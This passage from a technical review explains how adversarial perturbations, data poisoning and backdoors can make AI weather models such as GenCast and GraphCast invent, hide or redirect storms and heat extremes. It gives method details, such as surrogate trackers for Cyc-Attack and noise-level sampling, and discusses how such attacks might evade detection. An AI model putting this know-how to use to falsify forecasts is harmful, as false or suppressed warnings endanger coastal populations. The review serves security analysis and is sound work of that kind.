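The perturbation budget limits the spread of the changes to each variable. It also requires them to average zero, because someone who controls only a small part of the world's observations could not plausibly make the whole planet appear warmer. After each round of the search, the program subtracts the average and, if the spread is still too large, scales all the changes down by the same factor. For example, changes of −1, 0 and 4 at three grid points would first become −2, −1 and 3. If their spread was twice the limit, the program would then halve them to −1, −0.5 and 1.5.

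GenCast takes 40 rounds of noise removal for each 12-hour step, or 160 for a two-day forecast, and tracing the gradient back through all of them takes too much computation. Earlier attacks on diffusion models avoided this by picking one noise level at random and removing all the noise at once. This gives an unreliable gradient. If the noise level is low, most of the next weather state is already settled, and changes to the input make little difference. If it is high, the same changes can make a large difference, but the effect depends heavily on the random noise the model started from.

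Imgrund and colleagues instead divided the range of noise levels in two and picked one level from each half. Their approximation goes from the higher level to the lower and then to a finished weather state, so a two-day forecast takes eight rounds. The program repeats the calculation 50 times, with new noise levels and new random noise each time, which favours changes that work whatever noise GenCast starts from. When the researchers used a single noise level and left the rest of the attack unchanged, the average effect on wind fell to 59% of its former size and the effect on rainfall to 34%.

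The experiments tested the attack on 100 places picked at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, including Leipzig, Suez, Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. For each place, the attack altered the input from two days before a random time in 2022, and the result was the median of an ensemble of five GenCast forecasts. Separate attacks tried to raise the forecast wind speed, temperature and rainfall, with several perturbation budgets up to 0.25% added noise.

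A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the normal value for that place and date by more than a fixed amount. This amount was the 99th percentile of the largest yearly departures at each grid point in the ERA5 record, averaged over the globe. A departure this large would occur roughly once a century at a typical location.

| Forecast variable | Average added noise needed for an extreme | Average rise at 0.25% added noise |
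|---|---|---|
| Wind speed, 10 m above ground | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s (111 km/h) |
| Temperature, 2 m above ground | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rainfall over 12 hours | below 0.05% | 221 mm |

The rises in the last column are too large to be convincing. If the model forecast 45 °C for Leipzig in a week when 20 °C was normal, forecasters would look for a fault. The amounts in the middle column are more worrying, because they are enough to produce a forecast that calls for a warning but might still be believed by a forecaster.

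The researchers also ran two older attacks on GenCast, one designed for image generators and one for robot controllers. Neither could make it forecast extreme wind or rain within the 0.25% limit, and only the one for robot controllers could make it forecast extreme heat. Anyone attacking a diffusion model would therefore have needed a new method, but Imgrund and colleagues have since published theirs with its code.

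Places near the equator were slightly easier to attack than those further away. The researchers suspect this is because a grid with equal steps in latitude and longitude has fewer points per square kilometre in the tropics. Attacks on even the most resistant places needed less than 0.25% added noise on average.

### Hiding a real event

Hiding a dangerous storm could lead to more deaths than inventing one. Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide three past events by altering GenCast's input two and a half days before each peak, when its forecast was still correct without the attack.

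Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and flooding to India and Bangladesh in May 2020. The researchers aimed for as little rain as possible in the area where GenCast had forecast the heaviest falls, and the altered forecast showed none there. The steps in between also looked believable, because they showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and gradually weakening before it reached land.

The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing. The researchers targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the extreme temperatures also disappeared from neighbouring areas. Around the North Sea, the altered forecast showed 5 to 10 °C in the middle of summer, which any forecaster would question. The temperatures fell too far because the program was set to make the temperature as low as possible. The researchers suggest setting a specific target temperature instead.

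For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers tried to make the model forecast weaker wind at the original landfall point near New Orleans and stronger wind at another location. When they tracked the storm by its lowest sea-level pressure, the forecast path led to the new location instead of New Orleans. They had targeted only wind, but the forecast pressure changed along with it, so a forecaster who compared the two would not have found an obvious mismatch. Points on the one-degree grid are about 100 km apart, which is too coarse to place a landfall precisely. *Cyc-Attack*, from *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025), instead targets the storm's whole path.

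These three cases show that an attacker can hide or move a real event in a GenCast forecast. The researchers chose the events and, unlike in their tests of false extremes, did not run the attack on a large sample, so nobody knows how often concealment would fail.

### What 0.25% means

The program Imgrund and colleagues use can alter all of the more than five million values in each input state, because their method does not limit how many it changes. The claim in their abstract that the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements is therefore misleading. The percentages describe how much noise the program adds.

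The researchers limited the changes to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error, which they estimated by having GenCast forecast one step ahead and comparing the result with ERA5. If the background error for temperature were typically 1 °C, the changes would have a spread of 0.0025 °C.

However, their charts label the same percentages as an increase in noise, which could instead mean an increase in total variance. The variances of independent errors add up:

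$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_b^2 + \epsilon^2$$

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the background error and ε is the standard deviation of the added noise. If the total variance rises by 0.25%, ε is √0.0025, or 5%, of σ_b. In the temperature example this is 0.05 °C, 20 times the value under the first reading. The second reading fits the paper's detection test better, because the test usually caught the two older attacks and could hardly have done so if the noise was only a few thousandths of the background error. The paper does not settle which reading is correct. Under either one, the typical change is smaller than the error of an ordinary weather-station thermometer.

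Some changes could still be much larger than the typical one, because the limit applies to the spread over the whole globe. If the program put all its temperature changes into 1% of the grid points, each could be ten times as large without exceeding the limit. On the second reading, the changes near the target would then be around half a degree.

### Whether one satellite would be enough

Imgrund and colleagues argue that their budget is smaller than the error an attacker could introduce by tampering with one satellite. They reason that about 100 weather satellites feed ECMWF's data assimilation, so an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. Because observation error is usually larger than background error, they treat 1% of the background error as a cautious estimate of one satellite's share, and they set the budget at a quarter of that. *Guided Diffusion Sampling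 for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) repeats the conclusion that tampering with a weather satellite can misdirect forecasts.

The calculation makes the amount of noise plausible, but not its pattern. In the experiment, the program could set every variable separately at every grid point and height. Someone who controlled one satellite would have less control, because a satellite measures radiation in a limited number of channels, and data assimilation converts each reading into linked corrections to temperature, humidity and wind at several heights. They could produce far fewer patterns, and the one that GenCast is most sensitive to might not be among them.

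The argument about satellite coverage holds up well. A satellite in polar orbit covers the whole Earth in about 12 hours, the length of a GenCast step, so an attacker could influence almost every part of the grid in time for each new input state. But satellites differ greatly in how much they affect a forecast, so little can be inferred about any one of them from an average share. The researchers did not test altered satellite data by running them through data assimilation, so their claim about one satellite is an estimate. They rely on this estimate when they advise against large-scale use of AI weather models until the data sources can be trusted.

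### Changing one place and leaving the rest alone

An attack is easier to notice when its changes spread into neighbouring regions, as in the heat wave experiment. A careful attacker would want a particular forecast value in one place, no change anywhere else, and input data that still look like real weather. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed to balance these three aims.

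FABLE uses a wavelet transform, which splits data into a coarse pattern and fine detail. If two neighbouring points have temperatures of 20 and 22 °C, the coarse part is their average, 21 °C, and the detail is the 1 °C by which each differs from it. FABLE splits the data along latitude, longitude and time. It then searches for changes that produce the chosen forecast, penalising changes to the coarse pattern more than changes to fine detail. Real temperatures vary smoothly from place to place and day to day, and changes to fine detail disturb that smoothness less.

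The researchers tested FABLE on two models, both much simpler than GenCast. One covers North America with 1,320 grid points and uses 12 days of weather to predict the next 12. The other is a version of FourCastNet retrained to predict a single variable on a coarse global grid, with points more than five degrees apart. For temperature, they tried to shift the forecast by 9 to 10 °C. For rainfall at ten US cities, they tried to turn an ordinary forecast into one in the wettest 5%, or a very wet forecast into one in the driest quarter. They ran 4,800 tests for each North American variable and 3,000 for each global one.

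The table below shows how far the altered forecasts were from the attacker's target, in standardised units. Smaller errors are better for the attacker. Errors are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Forecast | FABLE | Best competing attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American temperature | 0.37 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| North American rainfall | 69.4 | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Global temperature | 3.0 | 0.6 | 37.6 |
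| Global sunlight | 3.9 | 1.5 | 61.7 |

FABLE came far closer to the target than random noise did, except for rainfall. It made the smallest changes to the input in every test, averaging about 0.2 °C for global temperature, but a simpler attack always came closer to the target. FABLE usually disturbed the rest of the forecast less than other methods did, though for global temperature the best competing attack did better on that measure too.

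FABLE was no better than random noise at producing the target rainfall, and the best competing attack was only slightly better. Imgrund and colleagues, however, found that rain was the easiest forecast to falsify. The difference may come from the models or from the goals. Imgrund and colleagues pushed rainfall as high as it would go, while Deng and colleagues wanted a specific amount in a specific city. A precise amount is hard to hit because rain is patchy, with many dry days and a few very wet ones. So a result for one model and one goal doesn't show that AI rainfall forecasts are easy to falsify in general.

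*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricted the attacker more directly. Its attack, WAAPO, can change only chosen variables inside a chosen area. It also penalises extreme values and abrupt jumps between neighbouring points, because without these penalties the altered area showed up as a patch on the map.

The researchers attacked the full-resolution FourCastNet using weather data from 2018, trying to make its next-day forecast look like its five-day forecast. When the attack could change all 20 variables everywhere, the altered forecast resembled the target more than it resembled the actual weather. Changing only the temperature near the ground worked about as well. When they restricted the temperature changes to a box over South America, the forecast inside the box changed but did not match the target. They suspect that the model dilutes local changes by mixing information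 between neighbouring areas.

The attack fell short of its target even though the box covered about 6% of the grid, an area far larger than a hurricane. This weakens the case that small, local attacks can work.

The attacks also made large changes to the values they altered. Arif and colleagues report that the total size of their temperature-only perturbation was 0.565 times that of ordinary random noise, and that the South American one was 0.105 times. But the noise covered all 20 variables over the whole globe. On only the values that the attack could alter, the changes were about two to two and a half times as large as the noise. If the noise was in standard deviations of each variable, as is usual for this model, the typical temperature change was more than 10 °C. Such a change might look smooth on a map, but anyone who compared the altered temperatures with thermometer readings would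 easily notice it.

### Poisoning the training data

All these attacks alter the input to a finished model. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting* (Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni, 2025) instead tests attacks that corrupt the data a model learns from. In federated learning, several organisations train copies of a model on their own data. A central server averages the weights of the copies and sends the result back for another round. The organisations can keep their data private, so nobody else can check it.

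The researchers divided a map of European temperatures from 2015 to 2020 into nine tiles and gave each to a simulated organisation. The nine organisations jointly trained a small network to predict the temperature three hours ahead. Some were malicious. They either lowered all their training targets by 2 °C, to give the shared model a cold bias, or set a square covering roughly a tenth of their tile to the highest temperature on the scale.

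One malicious organisation was enough to produce the cold bias. When it took part from the start, the shared model's forecasts were 1.9 °C too cold on average across the map, compared with 2.1 °C when five of the nine organisations were malicious. The hot squares worked only when a majority of the organisations were malicious. With five, the model's typical error rose from 2.0 to 4.7 °C, but with one or three it hardly changed.

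In the abstract, a single malicious organisation shifts forecasts by 1.7 °C, which is surprisingly large. If one of nine copies is 2 °C too cold, a plain average of their forecasts would be only about 0.2 °C too cold. Chichifoi and colleagues explain that the same bias enters the average repeatedly until it dominates, but the eight honest organisations also retrain on correct data in every round. The published results also contain a mistake. The 1.7 °C shift matches a run in which the organisation turned malicious halfway through, but the average absolute error listed for that run is 1.6 °C, and an average bias can't be larger than the average absolute error. All the error figures for that run are identical to those of a run with hot squares, so they were probably copied by accident. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the 1.7 °C figure.

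The study has little direct bearing on the cyclone models that agencies use now, because developers train those models centrally on ERA5. It would be more relevant if weather services began training a shared model on data they kept private.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons the training data of a global weather model. The closest parallel is *BadTime* (2025), which describes a backdoor in general-purpose forecasting models. An attacker who controls the training makes the model forecast normally until a short trigger pattern appears in a few of its inputs, and then produce a forecast the attacker has chosen. In a weather model, a backdoor would let the attacker time the false forecast for a particular storm. But the attacker would need to control the training and later get the trigger into the initial state.

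### From the experiments to a working forecast

The largest gap between these experiments and an attack on an agency is data assimilation. The attacks on GenCast and FourCastNet altered the gridded state, while most outsiders could at best alter observations. In a simplified, linear version of data assimilation, the two are related by

$$\delta = K d$$

where *d* lists the changes to the observations, δ is the resulting change to the initial state, and *K* is a matrix that gives the effect of each observation on each grid value. In the experiments, the program chose δ freely. An attacker who controls one satellite can choose only the entries of *d* that belong to it, and can therefore produce only some patterns of δ. With a working copy of the assimilation system, the attacker could search for the best *d* directly, but none of these studies tried it.

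Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge the gap but argue that their test is still realistic because the attacker adds only a little noise, which quality checks are designed to tolerate. That is a reasonable argument that the changes would pass the checks, but it doesn't show that an attacker could create the right changes.

Someone who falsifies observations would also have to act before the initial state exists. Imgrund and colleagues suggest working from a forecast of that state, but their published procedure starts from the actual states, so their results probably don't include any loss of effectiveness from an inaccurate forecast. An insider who could edit the initial state directly would avoid both problems. Computing the attack would not take long either. Deng and colleagues timed theirs on the coarse FourCastNet at under two minutes on a single graphics processor.

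Agencies also renew their forecasts every few hours, while the experiments falsified one forecast at a time. The National Hurricane Center would issue eight more forecasts in the two days between the altered input and the false storm, each drawing on new genuine observations. Imgrund and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps altering the data could also benefit, because each initial state builds on a short forecast from the one before. False data could accumulate, and the attacker might need only smaller changes each time. Nobody has run such an attack over successive forecast cycles, so it is unknown whether genuine observations would correct the false data.

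The attacks on finished models relied on access to the models' weights. Without the weights, an attacker would have to mount a black-box attack, trying changes and observing the results, which would take far too long on a live forecasting system. Imgrund and colleagues consider 1,000 trials very few for such an attack, and even those would take 500 days at one trial per 12-hour step. The attacker could instead train a surrogate model on published forecasts, but this would also be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

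An attacker could save time by calculating the changes on a model whose weights are public and hoping they also work on the one the agency uses. This might be possible with Google DeepMind's cyclone model, whose 2025 version is public. None of the experiments here tested whether an attack carries over from one weather model to another, and Deng and colleagues leave that question for future work.

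## Experiments that redirect the forecast path of a cyclone

An attacker who wants to cause a false hurricane warning on one coast, or prevent a real one on another, has to change the storm's forecast path over several days. The attack that moved Hurricane Katrina in a GenCast forecast did this indirectly, by lowering the wind speed in one place and raising it in another. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, a paper from Michigan State University, describes a more direct method, Cyc-Attack. The attacker chooses a complete false path, and a program searches for changes to the data that make the forecast storm follow it. To illustrate a possible motive, the paper includes a false path that takes Hurricane Irene, which struck the US East Coast in 2011, towards a region full of oil refineries.

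### Why a path is harder to falsify than a temperature

An AI weather model outputs the temperature in Leipzig, so the gradient directly shows which input changes would raise the forecast temperature. But GraphCast, the model used in these experiments, does not output a storm's path. A cyclone tracker, TempestExtremes, derives the path from the forecast maps by applying a list of rules.

The tracker first finds points of low pressure with no deeper low within 6 degrees. The pressure must rise by 2 hPa within 5.5 degrees of the point. The layer of air between roughly 5.5 and 9 km up must also be thicker above the point than around it, which is a sign of a warm core. The tracker then joins these points into paths and keeps a path only if the storm lasts at least 54 hours and has winds of 10 m/s or more in at least ten time steps.

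Each rule gives a yes or a no that changes only when a value crosses a threshold, so the result has no useful gradient. Suppose the pressure around a point rises by only 1.5 hPa, too little for the tracker to find a storm. If an attacker increases the rise to 1.6 hPa, the tracker still finds no storm, and its output doesn't show that the change was in the right direction.

The attacker could train a surrogate model to imitate the tracker, but this is difficult too because storms occupy less than 0.01% of grid cells. The Michigan State researchers tested their surrogate on maps with 578 storm positions among nearly 42 million cells. A network that never predicted a storm would have been right about more than 99.99% of those cells, but it would have been useless to an attacker.

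### How Cyc-Attack works

Cyc-Attack's surrogate is a type of neural network designed to label parts of an image. It uses maps of pressure, wind, upper-air thickness and ground elevation to estimate the probability that the tracker would find a storm in each grid cell. Because this probability can change by small amounts, such as from 3% to 4%, the surrogate has a gradient even where the tracker's output stays the same.

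To deal with the rarity of storms, the researchers widened the storm labels in the training data. The cell with the storm keeps a label of 1, and its neighbours get smaller values:

$$\text{label} = e^{-r^2/2s^2}\;\text{ if } r \le R, \qquad \text{label} = 0\;\text{ if } r > R$$

Here *r* is the distance from the storm in grid cells, *s* sets how quickly the label falls, and *R* is the radius at which it stops. If *s* is 1 and *R* is 2, a cell next to the storm gets 0.61 and a cell two steps away gets 0.14, so a near miss counts as partly correct.

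The training also gives more weight to cells that the network gets wrong. It multiplies the error in an empty cell by the square of the storm probability that the network gave it, so an empty cell with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 0.0001, while one with a probability of 90% gets 0.81. The millions of empty cells that the network easily gets right therefore have little effect on the training.

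With the extra weight but no widening, the surrogate found 99% of the storm positions in the test, but it also marked about 280,000 empty cells as storms. With a radius of two cells, it found 81% and wrongly marked only about 8,000, most of them close to real storms.

The attack then needs a believable false path. The program starts this path where the original starts and moves the storm the same distance every six hours, but in a different direction, so the false storm travels at a realistic speed. Next, the program repeatedly adjusts the data along the surrogate's gradient to raise storm probabilities on the false path and lower them on the original.

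An error in the surrogate could stop this search too early. If the surrogate already detects a storm at a point on the false path where the tracker detects none, the program would change nothing there. Cyc-Attack identifies such points in advance and gives them full weight in the search.

It also keeps its changes close to the two paths by making smaller adjustments further away and penalising any that remain. In tests on ten storms, the attack achieved 75% of the false paths, but only 3% without these distance weights. Without the widened labels, which the program also uses for the false path, it achieved 50%. Widening the labels too far made the false storm zigzag, because the tracker could choose among too many neighbouring positions.

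### Altering the finished forecast

The researchers tested Cyc-Attack at two points in the forecasting process. In the first set of experiments, GraphCast ran normally and Cyc-Attack altered its forecast before the tracker read it. In the second, Cyc-Attack altered the two weather states that GraphCast starts from.

The experiments used two sets of storms. The larger set has 285 storms from 2019 to 2024, with three-day forecasts. The tracker found a path in GraphCast's forecasts for only 149 of them, so the attack had no path to falsify for the other 136. The smaller set has ten major storms, including Hurricane Irene and Typhoon Haiyan, with 9.5-day forecasts.

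An altered forecast counted as following the false path if it matched at least half of the path's positions. A position matched if the forecast placed the cyclone within 1 degree (about 110 km) of it in the larger set, or within 2 degrees in the smaller set.

| | Finished forecast, 285-storm set | Finished forecast, ten storms | GraphCast's input, ten storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False paths reached | 56% | 75% | 65% |
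| Individual storm positions reproduced | 30% | 56% | 38% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 8% | 24% |
| False paths reached by the best competing attack | 32% | 22% | 4% |

A false alarm here is a storm path in the altered forecast that shares no position with the attacker's path. ALA, the competing attack in the last row, comes from research on renewable energy forecasts. The researchers also adapted Imgrund and colleagues' search method to this task. On the finished forecasts, it reached 30% of the false paths in the larger set and 10% in the smaller one.

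The test on the ten storms also used a looser standard for a match, so its higher score doesn't show that longer forecasts are easier to falsify.

An attacker with access to the forecast files could edit them without Cyc-Attack. Cyc-Attack's advantage is that it changes very little of the data, although it could alter individual values by up to ten standard deviations. The experiments also show little about AI weather models, because the program never uses GraphCast's gradients. The same method should work on the output of a physics-based model, since the tracker applies the same rules to both.

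### Altering GraphCast's input

The attack on GraphCast's input has two stages. The program first falsifies the finished forecast, as before, and then searches for changes to the two input states that would make GraphCast produce a similar forecast. This is harder than falsifying the finished forecast alone, because the program can no longer place a storm at any location, only where GraphCast can be made to forecast one.

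Cyc-Attack still reached 65% of the false paths, but nearly a quarter of the storm paths it produced were false alarms. An extra cyclone on the map would probably alert a forecaster to the attack. The sample is also small. The two rates match 11 and 4 out of 17, so a few storms more or less could change them considerably.

The choice of model also limits the result. The researchers used a reduced version of GraphCast with grid points one degree apart, trained on weather from 1979 to 2015. At least four of the ten storms, including Irene and Haiyan, occurred in those years, so they were in the training data. An attacker would face a storm that is new to the model, and nobody knows whether its forecast would be easier or harder to falsify.

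An attacker would have time to compute new changes to the input for every six-hourly forecast. Training the surrogate took about six hours, and each attack then took about nine minutes on a single graphics processor.

### Hurricane Zeta

The researchers used Hurricane Zeta, which struck Louisiana in October 2020, to test how far they could move a storm's forecast path by altering GraphCast's input. They first tried to remove the storm from the forecast, and the tracker no longer found it. They then tried to move the forecast onto four false paths at different distances from the original.

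| Average distance of the false path from the original | Storm positions reproduced | False path reached |
|---|---|---|
| about 755 km | 0% | No |
| about 480 km | 40% | No |
| about 240 km | 40% | Yes |
| about 180 km | 50% | Yes |

With the most distant false path, the original storm disappeared from the forecast, but no storm appeared where the attacker wanted one. At 480 km, the forecast storm followed the first part of the false path and then diverged from it. An earlier version of the paper, which calls the storm Delta, describes a simpler attack with a similar outcome, in which the original path vanished and only part of the false one appeared.

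In this test, hiding the storm or shifting it moderately was easier than sending it far away. The researchers suggest that a distant path may require larger changes than the attack allows, and that two input states may not give enough control over the 38 forecast steps that follow. The tracker's rules probably also contribute. An attacker can erase a path by breaking enough rules to leave fewer than ten valid positions, while a false storm has to satisfy all the rules at ten or more time steps.

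The results for the two nearest false paths overstate what the attack achieved. Positions counted as matching if they were within about 220 km of each other, and the false paths start at the original storm and move away from it. If the gap grew steadily and averaged 180 km, about 60% of the positions on the original path would be within 220 km of the false one, enough for an unaltered forecast to pass the test. With an average gap of 240 km, an unaltered forecast would have narrowly failed, so of these two results, only the 240 km one shows that the attack had an effect on this measure.

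A 240 km shift could still matter for a warning. The hurricane warning for Isaias covered roughly 150 km of coast on either side of the forecast landfall point. If forecasters had relied entirely on a track that was wrong by 240 km at the coast, the storm would have come ashore outside the warning zone.

The failed attempt at 755 km removed Zeta from the forecast without producing a storm elsewhere. That would have been enough for an attacker who only wanted to leave a coast unprepared.

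### How large the changes were

The attack on GraphCast could change any input value by up to three standard deviations of that variable. If the standard deviation is calculated over the whole globe, as is usual for these models, it is roughly 13 hPa for sea-level pressure. The attack could then change the pressure at a single point by about 40 hPa, which is the difference between the pressure on an ordinary day and the pressure in a hurricane.

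Most changes were much smaller. The researchers report an average of 0.05, which would be less than 1 hPa if that figure is also in standard deviations. Even that average is far larger than Imgrund and colleagues allowed in their attack on GenCast. Their limit would keep typical pressure changes to at most 0.1 hPa where the background error is 2 hPa. Cyc-Attack therefore doesn't show that changes as small as measurement noise can send a storm along a chosen path.

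*Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* checks whether the altered inputs looked physically realistic by comparing them with the highest and lowest values in the data for the 285 storms. Wind and pressure stayed within that range. The heights of two pressure levels in the upper air went outside it, by an amount the paper describes as slight.

A forecasting centre that compared heights with temperatures would have a good chance of noticing the altered inputs. Converted to metres, their 500 hPa level reached about 6,460 m, which is 430 m above the highest value in the comparison data. Their 300 hPa level was about 770 m too high. Warm air takes up more space, so to lift the 500 hPa level by 430 m, the air below it would have to be about 20 °C warmer, unless the pressure at the ground also rose sharply.

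The researchers suggest lowering the limit to avoid such values, but this would probably make the attack less effective. When they lowered the limit for the attack on finished forecasts, the changes became harder to detect, but the false paths became much less accurate. Even with the higher limit, a simple anomaly detector at first missed most of the altered inputs.

### Attacks on a finer grid

A one-degree grid is too coarse to show the structure of a hurricane, whose strongest winds may all fall within a single cell. The full version of GraphCast has 16 times as many points in the same area, so a false storm would need more detail to be convincing.

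Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, tried attacks at this finer resolution on Operational GraphCast, a version of the model for live data. They wanted to create synthetic cyclones for research. Standard attacks effectively controlled the storms' tracks, although the conference abstract doesn't give distances or success rates.

The attacks made the forecast storms look unrealistic by smoothing out the steep changes in wind, temperature and pressure that real cyclones have near the centre. AI models already tend to blur storms because of how developers train them. A model that forecasts a sharp storm 100 km from its true position is penalised twice, once for the storm that isn't there and once for the one it missed. A blurred storm gets a smaller penalty. The attacks made this blurring worse, even on a version of GraphCast retrained to show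 finer detail.

The blurring might not alert forecasters to a false track, because they know that AI models make storms too weak and rely on the models mainly for position. They could mistake a blurred storm in the wrong place for an ordinary model flaw unless someone compared the forecast with the same model's earlier ones.

Google DeepMind's cyclone model produces storm tracks directly, so an attacker with its weights might be able to compute the gradient of the track itself, without a surrogate for the tracker. None of these experiments tested this attack.

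### Moving a storm by changing the weather around it

Hurricanes move with the larger winds around them, so an attacker could target those winds instead of the storm itself. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used the gradients of a weather model to produce plausible storms that have never occurred. They intended the method for emergency planning and the study of extreme weather, but it is close to a targeted attack.

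Their example was Hurricane Sandy, which turned west in 2012 and struck the US mid-Atlantic coast. Hakim and Agrawal took five hurricanes that had stayed offshore near that coast and searched for small changes to the initial state that would produce a deep low near Sandy's landfall point two to four days later. They used NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale motion of the air and corrects the result with a neural network. The search minimised a total of three penalties, here slightly simplified:

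$$J = (h - h^*)^2 + \alpha\,\overline{\delta^2} + \beta\,\overline{(\Delta h)^2}$$

The first is the gap between the forecast *h* at the landfall point and the target *h\**. Here *h* is the height of the 1,000 hPa pressure level, which falls as a storm deepens. The second grows with the changes δ to the initial state. The third grows with Δ*h*, the change in the height field during the first hour of the forecast, and discourages choices of δ that would produce a burst of unrealistic noise. α and β set how much each penalty counts.

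Hurricane Fiona headed for Nova Scotia in September 2022. In the altered forecast, its track hardly changed for the first day and a half, but the storm then turned sharply west and reached the mid-Atlantic coast, roughly 1,000 km from its position in the unaltered forecast. Its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, well below Sandy's 940 hPa. The altered forecasts for the other four hurricanes, including Maria in 2017, also produced a storm deeper than Sandy near the landfall point.

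Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal altered only the area around Fiona, the storm still moved north, but more slowly. When they altered only the rest of the atmosphere, it went to the mid-Atlantic coast, but was weaker than when they made all the changes together. The decisive change was to a trough, a southward dip in the jet stream. In the altered forecast, the trough shifted west, so it merged with the hurricane.

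The changes needed time to redirect the storm. When they came only 12 hours before the target time, the forecast kept Fiona close to its original track and showed a second storm forming at the coast.

Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts of Fiona with random temperature changes of about the same overall size as the deliberate ones, and none came close to the altered forecast in position or strength. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence* (2025) found that FourCastNetv2 kept the structure of its forecast even when its input contained a lot of random noise.

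Fiona's 1,000 km shift is compatible with the failure to move Zeta 755 km because the experiments had different goals. Hakim and Agrawal needed a deep low at one place and one time, while Cyc-Attack has to match half of a path that lasts for days. Hakim and Agrawal also chose storms with tracks similar to Sandy's. An attacker could probably move a forecast storm a long way if a nearby trough could plausibly carry it there, but would have much less choice of destination.

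Observations might reveal the changes Hakim and Agrawal made. Fiona's central pressure was 8 hPa lower in the altered initial state, which a reconnaissance aircraft would easily detect, though the difference was 4 hPa or less for the other four hurricanes. Half a day before landfall, the trough was slightly colder at its coldest point than any balloon measurement on record for that date and hour at Wallops Island, Virginia. The model's grid points are also 2.8 degrees apart, too far to show the core of a hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal fed the altered initial state to two finer versions of NeuralGCM, each with its own trained network, the storm still arrived within one coarse grid cell of the same place. This suggests that an attack designed for one model can also work on closely related ones.

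### How far an ordinary-sized error can move a storm

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, kept their changes to about the size of the errors that real initial states contain. They used FuXi, an AI weather model with the same quarter-degree grid as the full GraphCast, and looked for the changes that would alter a five-day forecast the most:

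$$\max_{\delta}\;\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon$$

This formula measures how different the weather becomes around the storm's forecast position. It doesn't specify a direction, unlike an attacker's formula, which would have a target. The limit ε applies to a single measure of energy that combines wind and temperature changes. It corresponds to a wind change of about 0.9 m/s, or a temperature change of about 0.5 °C, throughout the western North Pacific.

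For Typhoon Chanthu in 2021, FuXi's ordinary forecast stayed within 100 km of the real track for five days. The altered forecast was more than 1,400 km from the real track by the fifth day and showed the storm heading west to southern China instead of turning north. The shift was less than 400 km with a quarter of the allowed energy and about 1,600 km with double the allowed energy.

This is more worrying than Cyc-Attack in one respect, because changes of this size would be hard to tell from the errors that every initial state contains. Those errors usually do much less harm. FuXi's ordinary five-day forecasts for the study's 12 storms were off by an average of 272 km. But the method doesn't let an attacker choose where the forecast sends the storm. That would seriously limit an attacker who wants to threaten a particular port, but not one who only wants to keep a warning away from the coast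 that the storm will really hit.

The changes also covered a very large area, which for Chanthu reached more than 2,000 km from the storm, as far as a trough over western China. When Pu and colleagues tested parts of the area separately for three typhoons, two responded most to changes far from the storm and one, Chan-hom, to changes near its centre. For all three, changing the whole area at once had a much larger effect than changing any one part.

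An attacker could therefore shift the forecast paths of some storms without altering the data forecasters watch most closely, which come from the storm itself. But the attacker would need to control data across much of an ocean and the neighbouring continent, as a satellite operator might.

Pu and colleagues then added the changes they had calculated with FuXi to the initial state of WRF, a physics-based model. Its forecast for Chanthu also went more than 1,400 km off course.

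## Studies of whether the weakness lies in the model or the atmosphere

Pu and colleagues' WRF forecast of Typhoon Chanthu bears on whether the weakness lies in the AI model or the atmosphere, which the attack papers leave open. Small differences grow in the real atmosphere, so a well-chosen change to the initial state should spoil the forecast of any realistic model. AI models have an extra weakness if they also respond to changes that would make no difference to real weather. A physics-based model given the same false data should go wrong in much the same way if the attack exploits the atmosphere's own sensitivity, but its forecast should hardly change if the attack exploits a fault in the network.

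### How small errors grow

In 1963, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a simplified layer of fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Here *x* describes how fast the fluid overturns, and *y* and *z* describe temperature differences within it. The equations contain nothing random, yet two almost identical starting states eventually follow very different paths. How soon they separate depends on where they start. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, show that over a short forecast, small changes to some starting states hardly matter, while small changes to others lead to a very different outcome.

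Cyclones differ in the same way. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the calculated changes affected the path of Typhoon Chan-hom, which interacted with a trough in the westerly winds, more than that of Typhoon Maysak, which was far from one.

AI weather models reproduce this growth of errors. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) added random errors to the pressure-level heights in GraphCast's input. These errors were about a quarter as large as those in ECMWF's initial states. Their effect on the forecast shrank at first, then doubled about once a day from the third day, a rate that multiplies an error by about 32 in five days.

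Errors take about as long to double in physics-based models as in AI models. In detailed physics-based models, very small-scale errors also grow rapidly at the start, which does not happen in AI models. So AI models do not seem more sensitive than physics-based models to ordinary random errors, and they may be less sensitive at small scales.

### Calculated changes in physics-based models

Meteorologists were calculating which small changes would most affect a physics-based forecast long before AI weather models existed. Their main tool is adjoint sensitivity, which gives the gradient of one feature of the forecast, such as the wind speed over a port.

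Specialists start by writing a linear version of the forecast model, in which doubling a change to the initial state doubles its effect. In this version, a small change δ becomes *M*δ by the end of the forecast, where *M* is a very large matrix. If *J* is the feature of interest, the adjoint model gives its gradient for every initial value at once:

$$\nabla_{\text{start}}\,J = M^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_{\text{end}}\,J$$

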